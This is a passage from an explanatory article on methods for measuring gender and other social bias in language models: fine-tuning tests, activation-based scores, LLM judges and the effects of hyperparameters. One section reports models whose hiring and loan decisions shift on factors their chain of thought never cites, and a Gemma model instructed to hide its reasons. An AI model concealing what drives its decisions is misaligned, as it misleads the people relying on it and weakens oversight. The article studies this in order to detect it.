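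The ranking is more convincing than any single correlation. AULA comes first, AUL second and the template score last in all four combinations of model and corpus, which would be very unlikely if the order were random. However, the combinations are not independent, because they use the same test material and BERT and ALBERT learn from the same two corpora. A quirk of the sentences could therefore produce the same order each time.

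The agreement with human annotation is also weaker than it looks. Four measures can be ordered in 24 ways, but AUL and AULA are nearly identical, so there are in effect only three measures to order, and their order would match by chance about one time in six. The human test is also flawed because it assumes that the model shares the annotators' stereotypes. If a model had no bias, an accurate measure would have no basis for separating the pairs and would score 0.5.

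The method still depends on annotation, because four of the five measures need sentence pairs that people have written and labelled as stereotyped. The quality of such pairs is disputed. In *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý found that the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measures gave illogical results once suitable control sentences were added. The template score doesn't need these pairs, but it ranked last of the five.

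The evidence for the new ranking also comes from human annotation. Where the two rankings agree, the new method is a cheaper substitute for annotation, but they disagree about two of the measures on ALBERT, and the experiment doesn't show which ranking is right. The template score has no human figure to compare against, so only the new method supports ranking it last.

### An imbalance is not a stereotype

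A more basic problem is what r changes. Suppose that "nurse" occurs in 3 of every 1,000 female sentences and 1 of every 1,000 male ones, and that "engineer" has the opposite pattern. (These figures are invented.) Because Kaneko and colleagues sample at random from two fixed pools, these rates stay about the same at every r. The odds that a sentence containing a word x is male are:

odds = r / (1 − r) × P(x | male sentences) / P(x | female sentences)

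The part with r is the same for every word. The ratio on the right is what distinguishes "nurse" from "engineer", and r doesn't affect it. A model that reproduced these odds exactly would give the following results:

| Male share r | Probability of "she" for "nurse" | Probability of "she" for "engineer" | Stereotyped sentences preferred | Template score for "nurse" (female minus male) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
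| 0.1 | 96% | 75% | 1 of 2 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 2 of 2 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 4% | 1 of 2 | 1.10 |

At r = 0.1 the model prefers "she" for both jobs, and at r = 0.9 it prefers "he" for both. It follows both stereotypes only at r = 0.5. The share of stereotyped sentences it prefers rises and then falls as r increases, so that share has zero correlation with r even though every count is correct.

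Four of the five measures count stereotyped sentences in this way, so their scores don't show whether a model favours male or female sentences. Kaneko and colleagues nevertheless expect an accurate measure to indicate male bias at high r and female bias at low r. A simple preference for male sentences would produce that pattern only if the stereotyped sentence were male in more than half of the pairs. If it were male in 60 per cent of them, a model that always chose the male sentence would score 60 and one that always chose the female sentence would score 40. If it were male in only 40 per cent, those scores would be swapped and the correlation would be negative. Kaneko and colleagues don't report how often the stereotyped sentence is male.

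The wording of the pairs can also shift the score when a model has learned no bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the language model Pythia 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.8 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs gender items before any training.

Kurita and colleagues designed the template score to cancel a general rise in "he" by correcting for baseline probabilities, so it stays at 1.10 in the example. Its low correlations with r may therefore mean that the correction works. Kaneko and colleagues instead conclude that the template score is inaccurate, citing earlier criticism of templates. But Kurita and colleagues found that the score detected statistically significant associations in BERT in all five categories they tested, while the Word Embedding Association Test detected none.

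The average probability of "he" for neutral occupations follows r closely. Kaneko and colleagues used this average only to check their models. It would probably correlate with r more strongly than any of the five measures, even though it contains no information about which jobs a model associates with women.

*Stereotype and Skew* (De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) names these two kinds of bias. Skew is a preference for one gender's pronouns, whatever the job. Stereotype is a tendency to match pronouns to the gender that people associate with each job. A model that used "he" for everyone would be heavily skewed without stereotyping any job.

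They measured both in sentences with a hidden pronoun that refers to someone's occupation. The figures are differences in F1, a standard accuracy score, in percentage points:

| Model | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 61.2 | 1.3 |
| BERT-large | 45.6 | 21.6 |
| BERT | 43.8 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24.0 | 26.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 23.5 | 31.4 |
| RoBERTa | 9.2 | 32.8 |

Models with more skew tended to show less stereotype. This may be partly arithmetic, since a model that nearly always answers "he" has little room to vary its answers by job. The same would apply to models fine-tuned with r near 0 or 1. Kaneko and colleagues' mixtures mainly control skew, so a measure could capture stereotype well even if its scores don't follow r.

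### The conflict with the shuffling test

Valentini and colleagues want a bias score to ignore this sort of imbalance. They regard the unequal frequencies of "he" and "she" as a separate bias, which anyone can measure by counting the words. They think a score for stereotyped contexts "should be independent of individual word frequencies".

Their shuffled Wikipedia keeps the imbalance between male and female words but destroys the contexts, and a measure passes if it returns zero. Kaneko and colleagues instead vary the imbalance while keeping the contexts within each pool, and a measure passes if its score changes. A measure that responded only to context would pass the shuffling test, but its score would not correlate with r. One that only compared the numbers of male and female words would follow r perfectly but report a strong male bias in shuffled text. The two tests therefore largely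 favour opposite properties.

The two groups' results conflict only partly, because the groups tested different measures on different kinds of model and because raising r can affect more than word frequencies. For example, if the male pool contains more sentences about football, a higher r also means the model trains on more text about football, which could change its other associations.

In 2021, Kaneko and Bollegala took a position closer to Valentini and colleagues'. They objected to the StereoSet score because a model may find "John" probable only because the name is common. They proposed AUL and AULA as measures less sensitive to word frequency. One of their examples pairs a sentence claiming that immigrants are only good at jobs without much human contact with a sentence claiming the same of Americans. "Americans" occurs 116,064 times in their corpus and "immigrants" 53,054 times. The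 CrowS-Pairs score was higher for the sentence about Americans, while AULA was higher for the stereotypical sentence about immigrants.

They also compared the bias scores for stereotypes about advantaged and disadvantaged groups, because words for advantaged groups tend to be more common. For RoBERTa, the two groups' scores differed by 9.0 percentage points with AULA and by 28.1 when the model had to predict every word with the whole sentence hidden. That baseline is extreme, because a model that sees no words can rely on little except word frequency, and none of the older measures hides the whole sentence. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (2023) nevertheless cites AULA's robustness to word frequency as a reason for using it.

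Yet of all the measures, AULA also correlates most strongly with r, which is a change in word frequency. Either AULA depends on frequency more than its designers thought, or the fine-tuning changed something else that AULA detects. The correlations with r don't show which explanation is correct.

Kaneko and colleagues advise against choosing a measure by its correlation alone, because even a highly correlated measure may not evaluate a model's bias sufficiently. They tested only gender bias, and only in English. They also acknowledge that researchers define social bias differently, and suggest that others could replace the mixtures with fine-tuning that fits their own definition.

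### Planting a specific stereotype

If bias means stereotype, the fine-tuning has to change the link between a group and a particular job or trait. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to raise and lower the bias in word embeddings. But the researchers used the Word Embedding Association Test to determine how much bias each embedding had, so they couldn't use the same embeddings to test that measure.

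In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023) set the bias themselves by randomly choosing the probabilities of different genders, ethnicities and religions for each of 100 occupations. In one version, for example, most cooks might be Hindu. They generated 29,800 sentences from these probabilities and continued training BERT on them. Because the links between occupations and groups were random, they could distinguish what BERT learned in the experiment from stereotypes it had already learned. They used 16 sets of probabilities and trained five models on each.

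They then correlated each occupation's bias score with the strength of the planted bias, meaning how far the planted probabilities were from equal shares:

| Measure | Gender (2 groups) | Ethnicity (5 groups) | Religion (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference for sentences | 0.64 | – | – |
| Direct Bias, a projection onto a bias direction | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Probability of each group for a hidden word | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

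The measure in the bottom row resembles the template score but does not correct for baseline probabilities. Its success suggests that probabilities in templates can reveal bias when the planted links differ between occupations. However, it had an advantage because the models were trained to predict hidden group words. Its result of only about 0.65 despite this advantage suggests that the models had not fully learned the planted bias, which limits how well any measure could do. The comparison also ignores the direction of the bias, so a model that linked cooks just as strongly with the wrong religion would fit equally well.

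*Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) adapted the method that uses r to a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The nurse is playing tennis" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman is playing tennis". A model that has learned the stereotype might answer that the first sentence implies the second, and that it contradicts "The man is playing tennis".

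The researchers trained models on 30,000 sentence pairs, half of them correctly labeled. They varied the share of wrong labels that matched the stereotype from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the other wrong labels went against it, so the total number of errors stayed the same. An older measure, which counts every wrong answer as bias, had a correlation of −0.263 with this share in English. The researchers' own measure, which counts mainly the stereotyped errors, had correlations of 0.999 in English, 1.000 in Japanese and 0.997 in Chinese.

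These figures show that a measure should separate stereotyped errors from other errors, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on ordinary models. The test items followed the same pattern as the training items and used the same few occupations. Anantaprayoon and colleagues concede that any method might get a nearly perfect correlation in such a narrow setting. The low end of their scale is also biased. With a share of 0, the training labels teach the model that a nurse is a man. A model that learned this perfectly would score 0 on their measure, the same as a model with no gender bias.

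More recent work plants narrower stereotypes, though for other purposes. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) add a new token to a language model's vocabulary to stand for an invented country. They train only that token's vectors, on 500 paragraphs that express one stereotype, such as that people from the country are always late. Leaving the rest of the model unchanged helps them find and suppress the parts that produce stereotypes. To measure the result, they have another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how strongly a text expresses the stereotype. When it rated two texts differently, people chose the higher-rated one as more stereotyped 88 per cent of the time.

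Mixing the 500 paragraphs with neutral ones in different proportions could turn this into a test of bias measures. Unlike r, the proportion would apply to one group and one trait, and the model could not already be biased about a country that doesn't exist.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) intervene earlier, by changing the text a model first learns language from. They find documents that mention chosen professions, swap the gender of the pronouns, and repeat that part of the training. Comparing the new model with the original shows what the swap changed. This method alters the links between gender and those professions in realistic text, but it requires access to the training data and saved intermediate versions of the model, which few commercial developers provide. The researchers also found that current ways of identifying the relevant documents don't fully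 explain a model's biases, so the number of swapped pronouns wouldn't give the exact amount of bias in the model.

Changing the prompt needs no training, so it takes much less compute. Kumar put a sentence before each test item asserting that common stereotypes about social groups are true, which should raise the score if the measure works. The score rose for all ten models in English, but only by 0.013 on average, and for nine of the ten in French, by 0.007. However, nobody knows how much such a sentence should raise the score.

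## Testing current language models without labelled test items

Many tests of language models depend on items that people wrote and labelled, and some of these tests are now too easy for current models. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note in *StereoTales* that Claude Opus scores 99.7 per cent on the BBQ benchmark. Such a high score leaves little room to compare models, which may still produce stereotypes when they write freely. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need no hand-labelled items, either by comparing vectors inside a model or by having other models write and score the test material.

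### Comparing concepts inside a model

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced BiasLens, which applies the cosine difference to these activations. Testing whether "doctor" is equally close to "male" and "female" requires a vector for each of the three concepts.

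The method starts with concept activation vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to a concept. GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about doctors, and the researchers add 150 random sentences from the web. They train a simple classifier at every layer to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The classifier's weights form the vector, which points from ordinary text towards text about doctors.

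Gao and colleagues then give the model a short opening, such as "Identified as", and keep adding the doctor vector to its activations until the classifier labels the text as being about doctors with 99.9 per cent confidence. They do this at each layer and compare the last layer's activations with those from an ordinary run.

Since raw activations are hard to interpret, they pass both sets through a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that rewrites activations as a much longer list, in which most numbers are zero and each of the others ideally stands for one recognisable feature. For Gemma 2 2B, it turns 2,304 activations into 16,384 features. The final vector for "doctor" is the change in these features:

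C(doctor) = normalized features with the doctor vector − normalized features without it

The same steps give vectors for "male" and "female", and the bias score is:

score = | cos(C(doctor), C(male)) − cos(C(doctor), C(female)) |

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the score doesn't show which gender is closer. Because the score can't be negative, random differences also push its average above zero, as with Sun's coin flips.

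Gao and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They report Spearman correlations above 0.85 with older measures, but only 4 of their 18 correlations are that high, and all four come from film and restaurant reviews. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. In the review tests, the target concepts were acting, comedy, music, food, price and service, and the reference concepts were positive and negative sentiment. With only six target concepts, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.94.

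For Llama, BiasLens had a correlation of 1.00 with one older measure and −0.94 with another. Those two measures rank the six topics in nearly opposite orders, so no new measure could have matched both.

The results on gender are weaker than they look. For Gemma 2 2B, BiasLens had a correlation of 0.79 with SEAT, a version of the Word Embedding Association Test for sentences. Gao and colleagues scored 40 occupations but used only the 15 with a significant SEAT result. Their significance test could detect only a male lean, so it excluded "receptionist" and "housekeeper", which had the largest SEAT scores. Adding the twelve occupations that lean just as clearly towards women, and ignoring direction, reduces the correlation to about 0.01 (calculated from their published scores, not reported in the paper). For Llama, the 40 occupations have only three BiasLens scores (0, 0.0039 and 0.0078). These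 are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that rounding hid any smaller differences.

Even a high correlation with SEAT would only weakly support the measure, because both compare cosines from the model's last layer and may share the same flaws. Comparing the measure with errors in classifying reviews is a more independent test because it uses the model's output, but it doesn't involve social groups.

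The sentences GPT-4o wrote could also cause errors. If GPT-4o tends to write "she" in sentences about nurses, the nurse vector may point towards "female" regardless of what the tested model has learned. The researchers told GPT-4o to avoid stereotypes, which may reduce this problem. They also cite the classifiers' average accuracy of more than 99 per cent as evidence that the choice of sentences matters little. But GPT-4o wrote all the sentences about the concept and none of the random ones, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising GPT-4o's style.

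Gao and colleagues also used BiasLens to look for biases that nobody had tested before. In Gemma 2 2B, the pair of groups that differed most in closeness to "surgery" was public and private insurance, with a score of 0.113. The same pair scored 0.003 in the larger Gemma 2 9B. No older measure of this bias exists to compare these scores with.

### Letting a model propose the biases

With BiasLens, a person still has to choose which concepts to compare. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step too. They looked for factors that change a model's decisions but aren't cited in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They asked seven models to accept or reject 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

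For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications and proposed factors that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It also described how to add each factor to an application and how to remove it. The researchers had a model produce both versions of each application. A judge model then rejected 42 per cent of the proposed factors because the edits risked changing something else.

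The analysis uses only the applications whose two versions led to different decisions. If a is the number that the tested model accepted only with the factor, and b the number it accepted only without the factor, McNemar's test calculates:

(a − b)² / (a + b)

Suppose an edit changes 200 of the 2,500 loan decisions, with a = 130 and b = 70. The test statistic is 18, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about twice in 100,000 tries. The effect size is (130 − 70) / 2,500, or 2.4 percentage points. If the new wording only made decisions less stable, a and b would both rise and their difference would stay near zero. The test therefore largely avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues found with counting changed answers.

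If researchers tested 100 factors that had no effect, each at the 5 per cent level, about five would still appear significant. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by the number of factors tested, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 factors, the threshold would be 0.0005, which the invented loan result would still meet.

Checking the results repeatedly as data arrive also produces false positives. The researchers started with about 200 applications, doubled the sample at each stage, and set a much stricter threshold for stopping early. If the final threshold were 0.0005, they could stop testing a factor after half of the applications only if its p-value were below about one in a million. They also dropped factors with less than a 1 per cent chance of becoming significant. Together, these rules reduced computation by about a third.

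Finally, they excluded a factor if the model cited it in more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. The table shows how many of the seven models had each remaining bias, and by how many percentage points it raised the acceptance rate:

| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
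| Ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Religious minorities | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Proficient English speakers | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writers | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

The automated search found gender and race biases in hiring that researchers had earlier found by hand, which is some evidence that the search works. It also found language and formality biases that were previously unknown.

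These results measure systematic changes in decisions rather than stereotypes themselves. A model could associate engineers with men and still favour female applicants for the software engineering job in the hiring task. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only for a systematic change in decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether a change is unfair.

A dash in the table doesn't show that a bias is absent, because the proposing model may not have suggested it, or the tested model's responses may have mentioned it openly. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in university admissions, mainly because its reasoning discussed so many of the factors. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's.

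To check their method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants and either hide or state the reason. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated. But every case contained a planted bias, so this check couldn't measure how often the method reports a bias that doesn't exist.

The published 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude zero for only 67 per cent of the detected biases, although they should normally do so for a result that passes a much stricter test. The intervals may ignore the pairing of the applications, which would make them too wide.

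### Searching free text for links between groups and traits

An older approach is to let models write freely and then look for patterns in the text. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions covering 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity.

They then looked for words that were unusually common in one group's descriptions. For each word, they calculated a log-odds ratio, much like the PMI score for text, and divided it by its standard error to get a z-score. A word counted as typical of Asian women if its z-score was above 1.96 in both the comparison with white people and the comparison with men. Up to about 25 of every 1,000 words with no real difference would pass a single comparison by chance.

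Cheng and colleagues chose white people and men as the reference groups because English texts often treat them as the default and mention other identities explicitly. Their method requires no list of stereotypes, but researchers must decide which group is the default.

Their results show why a fixed list of stereotypes can mislead. They first counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list about Black people when describing white people than when describing Black people. The only words from that list in the generated texts were ones that sound positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy" or "violent". The open search also found favourable words that the lists would miss, such as "independent", which appeared only in descriptions of women.

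*StereoTales* extends this approach to 23 models and ten languages. Le Jeune and colleagues combined 79 characteristics, such as "low income", with 36 situations, such as a job interview. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words for each combination in each language, for a total of about 650,000 stories. Three language models then identified the main character's other characteristics, such as religion, education and profession. An association between a given characteristic a and another characteristic b is measured by its lift:

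lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

The researchers found 1,580 associations. In ten of the models, for example, high-income characters were disproportionately Jewish, with a lift of 3.5. To count, an association needed a lift of at least 2 and had to pass a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. This correction limits the expected share of false results among those reported, so it is less strict than Bonferroni's, which limits the chance of getting even one.

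A lift can't exceed 1 / P(b), so it can never reach the threshold of 2 for a characteristic that more than half of the characters have. Le Jeune and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 made 60 per cent of its main characters women, which limits the lift for "woman" to about 1.67. Even if every administrative assistant in its stories were a woman, the association from that job to "woman" wouldn't count, although the one from "woman" to the job still could. Rare characteristics can have very high lifts, such as 116.7 from "child" to "asexual" in one model. Comparisons between models therefore depend partly on how common each characteristic is in their stories.

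An association isn't necessarily a stereotype. Many are trivial, such as the one between children and being a student, so Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. They called an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. By this standard, 118 of the 784 associations found in all languages combined were harmful, and each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful ones.

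The search needed no labels, but the harm figures are based on people's ratings. Those ratings came from one country, while about half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. A British rater may not know what an association in a Hindi or Arabic story suggests to local readers.

### Language models as judges

Since human ratings are slow and expensive, researchers often use a language model as the judge. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), models described the writers of 15 sentences in standard American English and in African American English. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the writer "lazy" for 3 of the standard sentences and 10 of the African American English ones. A judge model then rated the bias of such answers from 1 to 10. If the judge had learned the same association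 between dialect and laziness, it might not rate "lazy" as biased.

Ullasci and colleagues justify using a judge model by citing earlier work on gender bias. But a judge that works for gender may not work for other topics. When Le Jeune and colleagues had all 23 models rate the associations in *StereoTales*, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. The models overestimated harm on gender and underestimated it on age, religion, immigration, education and income. They also agreed with one another more than people did, so agreement between several judge models may only show that they make the same mistakes.

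Judges can also mistake an answer that discusses a bias for a biased one, a problem Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) encountered in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*. They had GPT-5-mini write questions that differed only in the user's sex, race or religion, and used the same model to judge the answers. In one question, a company founder asked for help with a proposal to divide shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40 per cent for a male user and an equal split for a female one.

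Their judge rates bias, relevance and acknowledgement separately, each from 1 to 5. Relevance is high when the answer ought to depend on the group, as with some health questions. Acknowledgement is high when the answer openly discusses the bias. If the model doesn't refuse to answer, a question's score is:

score = bias × (6 − relevance) / 5 × (6 − acknowledgement) / 5

An answer rated 4 for bias and given the lowest ratings on the other two criteria gets a score of 4. If the model fully acknowledges the bias, the score falls to 0.8, below the 1.8 needed for the question to count as successful.

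The method then rewrites high-scoring questions to find others that score higher. This search can also favour questions that the judge mistakenly scores highly, which happened in early versions. Staab and colleagues therefore had people check the final questions, and in a study with 47 participants, the judge's ratings correlated well with human ones.

Some checks need no human ratings. One is to add typos and informal spelling to the text and see whether the judge model's verdicts change. When Ryu and colleagues did this at a realistic level of noise, the most disruptive mixture changed 1.8 per cent of Gemma 4 12B's verdicts and 12.3 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's. Informal spelling combined with words such as "lah" and "yaar", from Singaporean and Indian English, changed 12.0 per cent of Llama's. Another is to run the judge twice on the same text. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini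 changed 6 per cent of its stereotype labels on a second run, even at a sampling temperature of 0. Both checks can reveal an unstable judge, but a judge that always made the same mistake would pass them.

Researchers usually test a judge model by comparing its answers with people's, but people may disagree because the question has no single answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses "stereotype" as an example of a concept too poorly defined to guarantee one correct label. Researchers usually handle this by having each person choose one answer and treating the majority's choice as correct.

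Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this discards information. Suppose that 100 people rate two sentences, and that anyone who finds both answers reasonable picks "not a stereotype" when forced to choose:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "stereotype" is reasonable | 20 | 20 |
| Only "not a stereotype" is reasonable | 80 | 30 |
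| Both are reasonable | 0 | 50 |
| Choose "stereotype" when forced | 20 | 20 |
| Accept "stereotype" as reasonable | 20 | 70 |

People give the same forced-choice answers for both sentences, but most could read sentence B as a stereotype and few could read sentence A that way. A judge that flags only B would seem wrong, although a moderator might want that verdict. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions. The judge should answer in the same format.

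Forced-choice agreement and the new method were compared on 11 rating tasks, with eight commercial models as judges. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30 per cent worse than those chosen by the new method. In a test on toxic comments, forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second from last, although Mistral Small was the best judge by the new method.

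The new standard still relies on human ratings. In the toxicity test, the dataset recorded only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an earlier version of their analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better judge if that share was 20 per cent or less, and Mistral Small was better if it was 30 per cent or more.

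## What default settings do to a bias score

Valentini and colleagues kept the default hyperparameters because they had no annotations to tune them against. They also wanted to test bias scores as social scientists usually compute them, with the defaults.

### The case for defaults and its limits

Keeping the defaults makes studies easier to compare. If two researchers analyse different corpora with the same settings, a difference between their scores can't come from the settings.

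Committing to the default settings before seeing any scores also stops researchers from picking settings that suit the result they want. Suppose someone tries ten settings on a text that contains no bias, and each setting has a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant score. If the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one significant score would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Results from the same text are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

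The default settings in these packages may not be right for measuring bias, because the people who write the packages have general uses in mind, such as finding words with similar meanings. A window that works well for that purpose may work badly for comparing "nurse" with "she" and "he". If every study uses the same default, they may all contain the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that their results are correct.

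Defaults also differ between packages. Du and colleagues used each package's default window, which was 5 words for skip-gram and 15 for GloVe. Valentini and colleagues also describe their settings as defaults, but they used a window of 10 for skip-gram, GloVe and PMI. They also trained GloVe for 100 passes, compared with 15 for Du and colleagues. The common window makes Valentini's three methods easier to compare with one another, but harder to compare with Du's embeddings.

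Window width matters for gender because a pronoun often comes some way after the noun it refers to. In "The nurse on the night ward had just finished her shift", "her" comes eight words after "nurse", so the sentence links the two words directly with a window of 10 or 15 but not with a window of 5.

A null test measures bias on shuffled text, where the correct score is zero. Choosing the settings that give the smallest scores on this test would favour settings, such as vector length, that shrink all scores, including those that reflect real associations.

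### Vector length and direct bias

Direct bias is a single score for a whole embedding, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced. The researcher first subtracts the vectors of paired words, such as "woman" minus "man" and "she" minus "he". The direction along which these differences vary most becomes the gender direction, g. The researcher then takes a list W of words that ought to be neutral, usually occupations, and averages the size of their cosines with g:

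direct bias = (1 / number of words in W) × sum over all words w in W of |cos(w, g)|

A word raises the direct bias score whether it leans male or female. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a direct bias of 0.08 for occupations in the Google News embedding, which has 300-dimensional vectors.

Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, tested how much this score depends on vector length. They trained skip-gram on a sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles, changing only the vector length, and also examined published GloVe embeddings of Twitter, Wikipedia and web text. Direct bias fell towards zero as vectors trained on the same text got longer. Training settings changed the score more than the choice of corpus did. The ranking of the Twitter corpus also changed with vector length, so Twitter could appear more biased than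 Wikipedia at one length but not at another.

Geometry explains much of the fall. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Direct bias discards the sign, so random directions give an average above zero:

chance level ≈ √(2 / (πd))

| Vector length | Direct bias expected from random directions |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.160 |
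| 50 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 0.056 |
| 300 | 0.046 |

The published score of 0.08 is about 1.7 times the chance level for vectors of 300 numbers. Random directions alone would produce 0.08 at a length of 100, and a higher score at 50. The score therefore means little without the vector length.

The number of dimensions also affects how unusual a single word's score is. Suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.18 with the gender direction. About one in five random 50-dimensional vectors would have a cosine at least that far from zero, compared with fewer than one in 500 random 300-dimensional vectors.

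These chance levels are only rough, because real word vectors aren't random. They vary much more in some directions than in others, so they can behave like random vectors with fewer dimensions. If the occupations and the gender direction effectively occupied 100 of the 300 dimensions in the Google News embedding, the chance level would rise to 0.08 and match the published score. A researcher could get a better baseline from the embedding itself by replacing the gender pairs with pairs of unrelated words, computing a direction in the same way, and repeating this many times to see what scores meaningless directions produce.

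In a simpler check of this sort, Mirzaev and colleagues drew random words from the vocabulary shared by all their corpora and found that arbitrary pairs also became less similar as the number of dimensions increased. They therefore attribute the fall in direct bias to the behaviour of cosines in high dimensions, and warn against concluding that adding dimensions makes an embedding less biased. They suggest compressing high-dimensional vectors into fewer dimensions to see whether the measured bias returns.

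The order of the occupations was more stable than the size of the score. Mirzaev and colleagues found that rankings from short vectors were inconsistent, but agreed much better at lengths of 128 and above. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for "homemaker" and "nurse" being the two most female occupations in the Google News embedding, since a random direction could put them anywhere. The Word Embedding Association Test is also less affected by vector length, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels any factor that shrinks every cosine equally.

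Mirzaev and colleagues accept direct bias as a way to rank corpora if all the embeddings use the same settings. They object to publishing the score without a full account of those settings. In their tests, the choice of words in the word lists also changed the score, but less than vector length did.

Du and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depended on the settings by retraining skip-gram on posts from a Reddit history forum, once with vectors of 100 numbers instead of 300 and once with three training passes instead of five. The reliability values of the bias scores changed, but the overall patterns did not. This gives some support to their conclusions about reliability, but the check covered only one algorithm and one corpus, and it left the window at 5. A score can also be equally repeatable at two vector lengths but larger at one than at the other.

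### Temperature, top-p and output length

Researchers who score generated text face a different set of defaults. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding algorithm then picks one. Temperature changes the probabilities before the pick. If z is the raw score the model gives a token and t is the temperature, the token's new probability is:

probability = e^(z/t) / (sum of e^(z/t) over all tokens)

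A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures increase the probability of the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the top one. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens.

Suppose that a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at probability 0.8 and "he" at 0.2, and that no other word is possible. The settings alone then produce quite different texts:

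| Setting | Texts with "she" | Texts with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 88% | 12% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 100% | 0% |

A researcher who counts pronouns would find either a moderate lean toward female nurses or no male nurses at all, depending on the settings, even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases. Scores computed directly from those probabilities, such as most sentence-pair scores, avoid this problem.

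Output length, the number of tokens a model generates, is a third setting. A longer text gives a classifier more material to judge and the model more chances to stray from the group named in the prompt.

The width of a window affects only the measurement, because Wikipedia stays the same whatever width a researcher chooses. Settings like temperature also affect what a product's users read. If a company runs its chatbot at a temperature of 0.7, then 0.7 is the right setting for testing it, whether or not that is the default. A researcher who wants to describe a model in general, across all its possible uses, has no single right setting to use.

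### Older models: reversals from a change of setting

Two studies from 2022 showed how strongly decoding could affect bias scores in the models of the time. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue openings from Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". They ran a toxicity classifier on the continuations and divided one group's average score by another's. The ratio for Sikhism to Hinduism was 18 when GPT-2 wrote 10 tokens and 3.8 when it wrote 40.

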